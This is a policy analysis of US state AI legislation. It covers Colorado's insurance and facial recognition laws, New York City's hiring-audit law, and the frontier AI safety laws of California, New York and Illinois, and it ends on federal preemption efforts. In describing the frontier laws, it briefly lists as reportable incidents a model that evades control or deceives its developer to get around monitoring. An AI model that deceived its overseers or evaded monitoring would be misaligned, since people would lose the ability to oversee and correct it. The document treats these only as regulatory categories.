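Colorado's SB 169 of 2021 bars insurers from using discriminatory algorithms and requires them to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, so an accountability bill can become law without Republican support if Democrats control the legislature and stay united.

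The next year, Colorado passed SB 113 on facial recognition with some Republican votes, including those of vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The new law paused new purchases by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group. Six academics supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Users of the technology were divided. The state's police chiefs' association favored a pause until there were rules, while the director of an information-sharing consortium argued that facial recognition could improve public safety.

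Jacobson and colleagues see SB 113 as a case of "subsystem shopping", in which sponsors place a bill in the policy area where it will meet the least resistance. They argue that the bill avoided the usual party fight over criminal justice because it covered schools as well as police. They also think academics can help win votes from both parties.

Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that SB 113 mainly bound government agencies, so no large private industry faced new costs, whereas SB 169 put duties on every insurer it covered. In larger samples, bills on government's own use of AI have also passed more often than other bills. The pause on purchases was a strict measure, which suggests that Republicans objected more to regulating business than to strict rules.

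### Did New York City's law work?

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a law can pass and still have little effect. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

An audit compares how often the software selects different groups. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue using the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender. They would miss software that scores older applicants lower, for example.

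In a check of 391 employers that Rice and colleagues cited, fewer than 5% had published an audit. Some of the others may not have needed one, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't easily verify those decisions.

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to gain that expertise. Mayuga also said the department had not received many complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

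The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the main figures:

- The department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.
- It reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.
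- When investigators made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, operators routed only three correctly.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

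None of this shows whether the audits reduced discrimination. That would require comparing hiring before and after employers adopted them, or comparing similar employers inside and outside the city. But the compliance record shows that passage is a poor measure of success. A legislature can pass a bill by leaving its coverage unclear and funding no enforcement, and a count of enacted laws will include it alongside laws that change what companies do.

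### Eight bills compared

Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their cases cannot show whether failed bills had the same traits. The table adds four failures, using the June 2021 version of AB 13 and the 2025 version of AB 1018.

| Bill and scope | Regulated parties | Main duty | Enforcement | Organized support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019), pretrial risk tools | Few: courts, local governments and toolmakers | Open records | Defendants can demand records in court | Bail insurers, ACLU of Idaho | Law, unanimous final votes |
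| Illinois HB 2557 (2019), video interviews | Many: employers using AI to analyze them | Notice and consent | None specified | Chamber of Commerce | Law, votes from both parties |
| Colorado SB 169 (2021), insurance | One industry | No discrimination, self-testing | Self-reporting | 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Law, party-line vote |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022), facial recognition | Police, schools and other public bodies | Pause on purchases, interim rules | State rules | Academics, police chiefs | Law, some Republican votes |
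| Maryland HB 1323 (2021), government systems | State agencies and vendors | Purchasing standards, no discrimination | Civil rights law | State civil rights commission | Died in committee |
| California AB 13 (2021), government systems | State agencies, vendors voluntarily | List of high-risk systems | None for vendors | Greenlining Institute | Stalled in committee |
| Washington SB 5356 (2023), government systems | State agencies | Reports, audits, no discrimination | Audits and a review board | 790 sign-ins | Died in committee |
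| California AB 1018 (2025), many decisions | Very many, in most industries and government | Assessments, audits, notice, appeal | Public officials, fines | TechEquity | No final Senate vote |

All four laws dealt with one technology or industry, while each of the failed bills covered many kinds of decisions. The number of regulated parties mattered less than this difference suggests. Illinois's law covered potentially thousands of employers but required very little of them. Washington's failed bill covered only state agencies, but complying with it would have been expensive, and the governor's office opposed it.

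Public support did not predict success either. Washington's bill did not get a committee vote, even though 790 people and organizations signed in to support it. Support from affected businesses seems to have helped more in Idaho and Illinois, perhaps because those businesses would otherwise have been the opponents most likely to persuade Republicans.

### Which predictors have the best evidence?

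These eight bills, the larger studies, and the comparisons of different versions of a bill together give a rough ranking, from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Predictor of passage | Best evidence | Main exception or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Milder duties | Similar proposals did better after sponsors removed duties | AB 1018 died after losing its audits |
| Support from both parties | The study of 1,419 bills | Colorado's insurance law passed on party lines |
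| Affected industries that support a bill or disagree about it | Idaho, Illinois and Colorado's facial recognition law | Colorado's insurance law passed over industry opposition |
| A suitable committee | The study of 1,419 bills | Unclear whether specialist committees help or hinder |
| Narrow scope | All four laws in the comparison | Most insurance, rent and employment bills of 2025 failed |
| Emphasis on transparency, with academic witnesses | Idaho and Colorado | Very few cases |

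The bills that passed tended to impose milder duties. This factor comes first because the evidence for it includes comparisons of similar proposals in the same state. Chaney's bill narrowly cleared committee, then won unanimous votes after he dropped the bias test. In California, an inventory requirement passed without opposition two years after AB 13 stalled, and the workplace bill that Newsom signed in 2026 required less notice than the one he had vetoed. In Colorado, seven legislators across both chambers voted against the replacement law, while 29 had voted against the stricter 2024 law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the frontier AI bills that became law were also the more modest ones.

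Even this evidence may overstate how much compromise helps. Sponsors mostly amend bills that are already moving, while bills that die on introduction keep their original text. Amended bills would therefore pass more often even if the amendments won them no extra votes.

The evidence for support from both parties comes from the largest sample, but bills may win that support partly because they impose milder duties. Researchers would need to compare bills with similar duties but different levels of cross-party support to separate the two factors. Illinois's two early hiring laws are a small example of how closely they are related. The notice law passed with support from both parties, and opposition emerged when legislators added a duty to report race and ethnicity.

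Industry support ranks lower because companies' positions are hard to observe and lobbyists choose which bills to fight. Jacobson and colleagues warn that industry lobbying has become better coordinated since the period they studied. A sponsor today may be less likely to face an opponent as isolated as Clearview AI was in Colorado.

Narrow scope probably helps a bill pass by reducing the number of opponents, but it does not protect the bill from the industry it regulates. Bills on a single industry did badly in 2025, while Colorado's broad law passed in 2024. The comparison of eight bills makes narrow scope look more important than it is. Even if nearly all the laws that passed were narrow, that would mean little if nearly all the failed bills were narrow too.

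Hindsight affects the whole ranking, because anyone who compares these bills already knows which ones passed and may describe a successful bill's duties as mild and a failed bill's as strict. Colorado's facial recognition bill could easily have looked too strict to pass, since it stopped police from buying a technology they wanted. Eight bills are also too few to separate the effects of six predictors, even if everyone agreed on how to describe each bill.

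A fairer test would score bills when sponsors introduce them, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could record each bill's duties, regulated parties, enforcement, sponsors and first committee, publish a predicted chance of passage, and check the predictions when the session ends. They would also have to score each amended version, because the bill that gets a final vote is often very different from the one introduced.

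## How did frontier AI safety bills become law in three states?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the developers of the most capable AI models. Over the same period, broad bills against discrimination by software failed almost everywhere. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse" of such protections. The frontier laws passed partly because they require less than their sponsors first wanted. The governors of California and New York each rejected a stronger bill before accepting a weaker one. The weaker versions mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois then copied most of their text and added a yearly audit.

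### SB 1047 and its veto

California came first, in 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, sponsored SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the attorney general. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and put duties on companies that supply computing power for training.

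The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 on August 28, 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

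Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models to regulate by the cost and amount of computing, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Accountability bills do account for this, but a year later he vetoed one of them, the workplace bill SB 7, as too broad.

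Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that any state law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener replied that the companies' existing promises were no substitute for a law because voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", according to his office.

### The working group and SB 53

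When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The 2025 final report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models recommended transparency and third-party audits, and called independent risk assessment essential, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

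Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it. The Assembly made the last major amendments on September 5, 2025, and the Senate accepted them on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. City & State (2025) reports that legislators had made significant changes at the urging of AI developers.

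California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) omits SB 1047's special liability for harm that a model causes, its shutdown duty, its Board of Frontier Models and its duties on suppliers of computing power. A developer still has to write a safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework, but it publishes the plan itself. The law protects employees who report dangers. It also starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if legislators fund it.

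SB 53 cites the working group twice in its opening findings but does not follow all of the group's advice. It does not require audits. Large developers only have to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, and say how much those assessors were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. Smaller developers do not have to do either.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it chose models by computing power and so would miss small, specialized ones. That objection cannot have been decisive, because SB 53 does the same. SB 53 partly addresses his concern by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and its findings include the possibility that smaller models will need legislation later. He more likely changed his mind because SB 53 dropped liability and the duty to be able to shut models down.

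### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores wanted AI developers to have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, disclose major incidents, and not fire employees who raise concerns. Legislators dropped the outside review and the employee protections before passing the bill in June 2025. Bores's office said state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the employee section.

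The bill still had one provision stricter than anything in SB 53. It would have banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The bill text published by the New York State Senate also required the safety plan to set out protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of such harm.

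New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second one that changes it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors had explicitly wanted a stronger law, as Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports, and at first neither side would compromise.

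They settled on California's text with a few additions. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

| Provision | RAISE Act passed in June 2025 | Final version |
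|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus smaller models trained to mimic them | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers with large revenues |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general, within 72 hours | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
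| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewrite also strengthened parts of New York's bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that California's law defined catastrophic risk more broadly than the June bill and had more detailed requirements. New York's law therefore gained a lower casualty threshold and a requirement to publish a report on each new model.

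Removing the ban still changed what the state could enforce. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Under the June version, the state could have argued that releasing the model was illegal because the risk was unreasonable. Under the final version, the developer must assess the risk, publish a summary and follow its own framework. It may then release the model unless doing so would violate that framework.

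It is unclear how much of this the industry asked for. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office said that large technology companies had spent millions on lobbying. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites unnamed sources who said that Hochul's proposal went further than the local trade group, Tech:NYC, had been pushing for, and that the group even preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul may have wanted to match California for its own sake, or she may have listened to companies not working through Tech:NYC. After she signed, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

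### Illinois and its audits

Illinois legislators had several frontier AI bills to choose from in 2026. *HB4799* closely followed SB 53 and, like it, proposed a public computing project, called ILCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's *HB4705* combined frontier safety with child protection and also covered large chatbot providers. *SB3444* would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

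Of these bills, the legislature passed only SB 315, which Didech sponsored in the House and Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored in the Senate. It has no liability shield and leaves out chatbots. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

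OpenAI supported SB 315, though it had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Anthropic also supported SB 315 and sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by passing similar laws.

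TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join a fierce lobbying campaign against the bill.

Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on site and take no copies. The audit report must explain any material failure to comply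 and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

TechNet's worry about subjective judgments applies less to this audit than it would to a test of whether a model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, made the opposite criticism, that a developer could promise to do "A, B, C, and D", do all four and pass the audit, but still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

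### The three laws compared

All three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants, however many people it affects.

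The table uses the texts of SB 53, the Illinois act and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains New York's amendments.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier developers | Train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
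| Large frontier developers | Also have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| All must publish | Basic facts about each new model, including intended uses and restrictions | Same | Same |
| Large ones must also publish | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
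| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Employee whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
| Private suits | Only by employees, over whistleblower rights | None | None under this law |

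Critical safety incidents include a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include cases outside a test where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The main fines in all three states apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year does not face them, though it must still publish basic information and report incidents. For large developers the fines are small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue and a much smaller share of what the biggest companies earn. Large developers may worry more about bad publicity or a suit by the attorney general than about the fines.

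New York's law may become stricter without another bill because it lets the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California gives its agency no such broad power. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the state programs, so those two laws should cost taxpayers little.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models everywhere. A company can meet most of the duties with one framework and one report for each model, but it must meet the 72-hour deadline for any incident covered by New York's or Illinois's law.

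### Do the laws only write down what developers already do?

Critics argue that the laws mostly codify existing practice, and the legislatures partly concede this. SB 53's findings say that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice", and New York repeated the passage almost word for word. The laws also leave each developer to make the difficult choices about which capabilities would be too dangerous, how to test for them and what to do if it finds them.

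A developer can even change the limits in its own framework. Suppose the framework bars it from releasing a model that scores above 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 60. Releasing the model would break the framework and could bring a fine. But the developer could first raise the limit to 70, release the model, and publish the new framework with its reasons within 30 days. The public would learn of the change, but the laws do not let officials reject the new limit.

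The legislatures' reply is that developers' practices varied too much to rely on. According to the same finding in SB 53, some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A law also binds the less careful developers, and stops the others from quietly dropping their frameworks when competition increases. It makes these commitments enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework or for making a materially false statement about it.

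The laws do more than require large developers to publish frameworks. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally before public release. They must also report incidents to the government by a legal deadline. Employees in California and Illinois have legal protection when they report dangers to officials.

The critics are therefore right about the central duty but not about the laws as a whole. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the new parts matter, because individual incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state agencies will publish only anonymous, combined figures. Publication starts in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

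### California's 2026 audit laws

California returned to auditing a year after SB 53. In June 2026, two legislators were promoting a pair of bills that would set standards for independent assessments of AI systems and models (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). Both bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, passed, and Newsom signed them in September. WilmerHale describes them as creating a state-recognized framework for AI audits that includes independent verification organizations.

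These laws address TechNet's objection in Illinois that nobody certifies AI auditors. An auditor that a state recognizes should be easier to trust than one that a developer chooses. But these laws only set standards for audits, while Illinois requires developers to have them. WilmerHale expects outside assessments to become more important to companies and advises those that rely on AI to watch the field closely. This suggests that the framework's effect will depend largely on how companies and officials use it.

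California did make audits compulsory for one product that year. Under SB 1119, operators of companion chatbots must assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Tobey and colleagues say it is the only US law that requires this of them. The legislature required these audits for a product that many parents worry about, but let AB 1018 die even after its sponsor had removed audits of decision software from the bill.

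### Where frontier bills shrank or failed

Several other states considered similar bills in 2026, but only Illinois passed a full version. Connecticut enacted only the California model's whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers. Its law does not require those developers to assess risks, report incidents or undergo audits. Whistleblower protection was probably the easiest part to pass, because it needs no new state office and costs a developer almost nothing until an employee comes forward.

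Massachusetts legislators were still considering proposals in July, and a frontier bill in Michigan has not passed either. A Minnesota bill took much of its wording from the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, including the requirement that protections "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". Legislators in another state have therefore copied the stricter text too, but no state has enacted it.

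Laws on companion chatbots spread much faster than frontier AI laws. Babwah Brennen counted 14 in the first half of 2026, including bills in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Frontier bills have done better than broad discrimination bills, but all three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, so their success doesn't show that such bills can pass everywhere.

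### Why these bills and not the discrimination bills?

The closest comparison is California in September 2025. On September 12, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan postponed AB 1018, her broad bill on automated decisions. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval the next day. Newsom signed it two weeks later, then vetoed SB 7 in October. All three bills faced the same legislature, governor and national political climate, so their different outcomes must come from the bills themselves or from who opposed them.

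Unlike the accountability bills, frontier laws put no duties on deployers. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. SB 53 therefore created no new paperwork for hospitals, grocers and landlords, and the courts, which had warned of high costs from AB 1018, had no reason to do so here. This probably explains why frontier bills faced fewer kinds of opponents and fewer problems with the state budget.

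The small number of regulated companies helped in the same way, but it was clearly not enough. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul struck out also focused on the largest models. CalChamber fought SB 1047 even though few of its members could ever have trained such a model. Both bills passed their legislatures comfortably, but the governors objected.

The best-supported reason is that those two governors accepted disclosure in place of liability or a ban. In California, the same sponsor brought a proposal to the same governor twice, and in New York, the sponsor negotiated two versions with the governor. In both states, the version without the strictest provisions became law. The California comparison is imperfect because other things had changed by 2025, including the arrival of the working group's report. In New York, only about six months separated the two texts.

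A bill with mild duties can still fail. The August 2026 version of AB 1018 had also dropped its audit and assessment requirements, and it failed anyway. Illinois, by contrast, added a duty that California and New York had left out, and its bill passed with almost no opposing votes.

The support of OpenAI and Anthropic helps explain that result. Legislators could answer TechNet's objections by pointing out that two of the companies facing the audits backed the bill. But the companies backed it partly because it was mild, with no new liability for harm and requirements close to those they already had to follow in California, so it is hard to count their support as a separate cause. It also mattered that the bill affected no other large industry. When Workday endorsed California's 2024 bill on automated decisions, thousands of employers and other deployers still had reason to oppose it, and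 the bill failed.

Expert advice seems to have mattered in California mainly because Governor Newsom had asked for it. He had called for evidence in his veto message and chosen the experts, so their report gave him a respectable reason to sign a second bill. Washington State's study group also agreed on recommendations, but the governor's office then opposed the bill based on them. The California report had less effect on the law's content. Legislators left out its advice on audits, the part most likely to meet resistance.

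Public fear of catastrophe is the hardest reason to test. Newsom already took the danger seriously in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. By 2026, Didech could cite an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous a cyberweapon to release to the public. Such events may have won votes in Illinois, but they came too late to explain the laws in California and New York. The focus on catastrophic risk may also have helped because conservatives did not associate it with diversity programs, as they had come to do with bills on algorithmic bias. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) only describes the law's duties and its precedents in California and New York.

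Copying explains much about how New York's and Illinois's laws passed, though not California's SB 53, which came first. Pages of both later statutes match SB 53, and another Illinois bill repeats even its findings. SB 53 was already law, and developers had to comply with it from January 2026, so the same rules in a second state added little cost and removed the risk of a conflicting law. Colorado's and Connecticut's algorithmic accountability bills had also shared a text, but no company was yet complying with it anywhere, and businesses had more to gain from stopping both.

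Copying California's law also limited how far New York's went. Hochul could offer the text California had just enacted and present it as a common standard, so she did not have to defend a weak bill of her own. Illinois added to that standard, but with the consent of the largest developers.

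## Can the federal government undo state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a bill to do so. President Trump can have the Justice Department challenge a state law in court and can try to withhold some federal money from the state, but he cannot repeal the law. Courts can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law during a federal campaign against state AI rules. So far, nobody seems to have challenged the Illinois law, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act in court.

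### What each branch can do

The Constitution's supremacy clause makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by listing what states may no longer regulate. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

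A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor. It also distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends states' power to regulate and need not set a federal rule instead.

The Constitution limits state laws even where Congress has not acted. A court can strike down a law that unduly burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak, and xAI made both arguments against Colorado's 2024 law. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states. Frontier laws are probably more vulnerable to the free speech argument, since they mainly require companies to publish a safety framework, but courts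 have often allowed states to require factual disclosures from businesses.

### Attempts in Congress

In 2025 Republican senators tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have blocked all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", according to LawAI, a legal research group. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had backed the moratorium, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republicans later dropped a similar block from the annual defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate majority leader John Thune called that measure "controversial" and thought both sides were "kind of dug in".

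The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It would have stopped states from enforcing both safety and discrimination restrictions on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the framework would have spared some state laws, such as general child-protection laws.

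Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. It would have banned state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ban would have blocked a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have made large developers hire federally licensed auditors, and would have let state attorneys general sue developers that broke the audit rules.

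On July 23, three House members from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind of statute the clause targets.

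The FRONTIER Act would be stricter in several ways than the state laws it would displace. Illinois's audits cover only compliance, but the act would also require the very largest developers to retain a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no official can do under the three state laws. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they are not among the three areas.

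The bill has not left committee, and it will die when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress. On November 19 Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

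| Federal measure | Intended effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Suspend most of them | Removed from the budget bill |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Challenge them in court, withhold funds | In force, but no court has struck down a state AI law because of it |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Preempt safety and discrimination rules, among others | A recommendation to Congress |
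| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Ban laws on AI development for three years | A discussion draft |
| Federal Trade Commission statement (July 2026) | Treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Preempt the main duties in frontier laws | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had declined to act. The text in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave several officials deadlines:

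- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".
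- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, starting within 90 days of the commerce secretary's list.

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. The order threatens only the program's leftover money, not the funds that pay for building networks. It also directs agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. These threats are limited because an agency can add a condition only if the law that created the grant allows it. It is unclear whether any state has lost money under the order.

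Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, but the order works by making state laws expensive to defend and keep. The Justice Department's lawyers have concentrated on laws other than frontier AI laws. After moving to join xAI's suit over Colorado's law, the department filed a statement in August supporting the company against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

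The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the preemption that the White House proposes to Congress. It does not stop the task force from suing over those laws.

In July, more than three months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its draft policy statement. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, so a court would still have to agree. The theory also applies poorly to the frontier laws, because they require developers to publish plans and report incidents, not to change a model's outputs.

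### Did federal pressure slow the states down?

States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Babwah Brennen, who runs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The number of states with new AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so the average per state with new laws rose from 3.1 to about 3.8.

Legislative calendars explain part of the decline. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Ten other states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1, and one of them, California, has since passed several.

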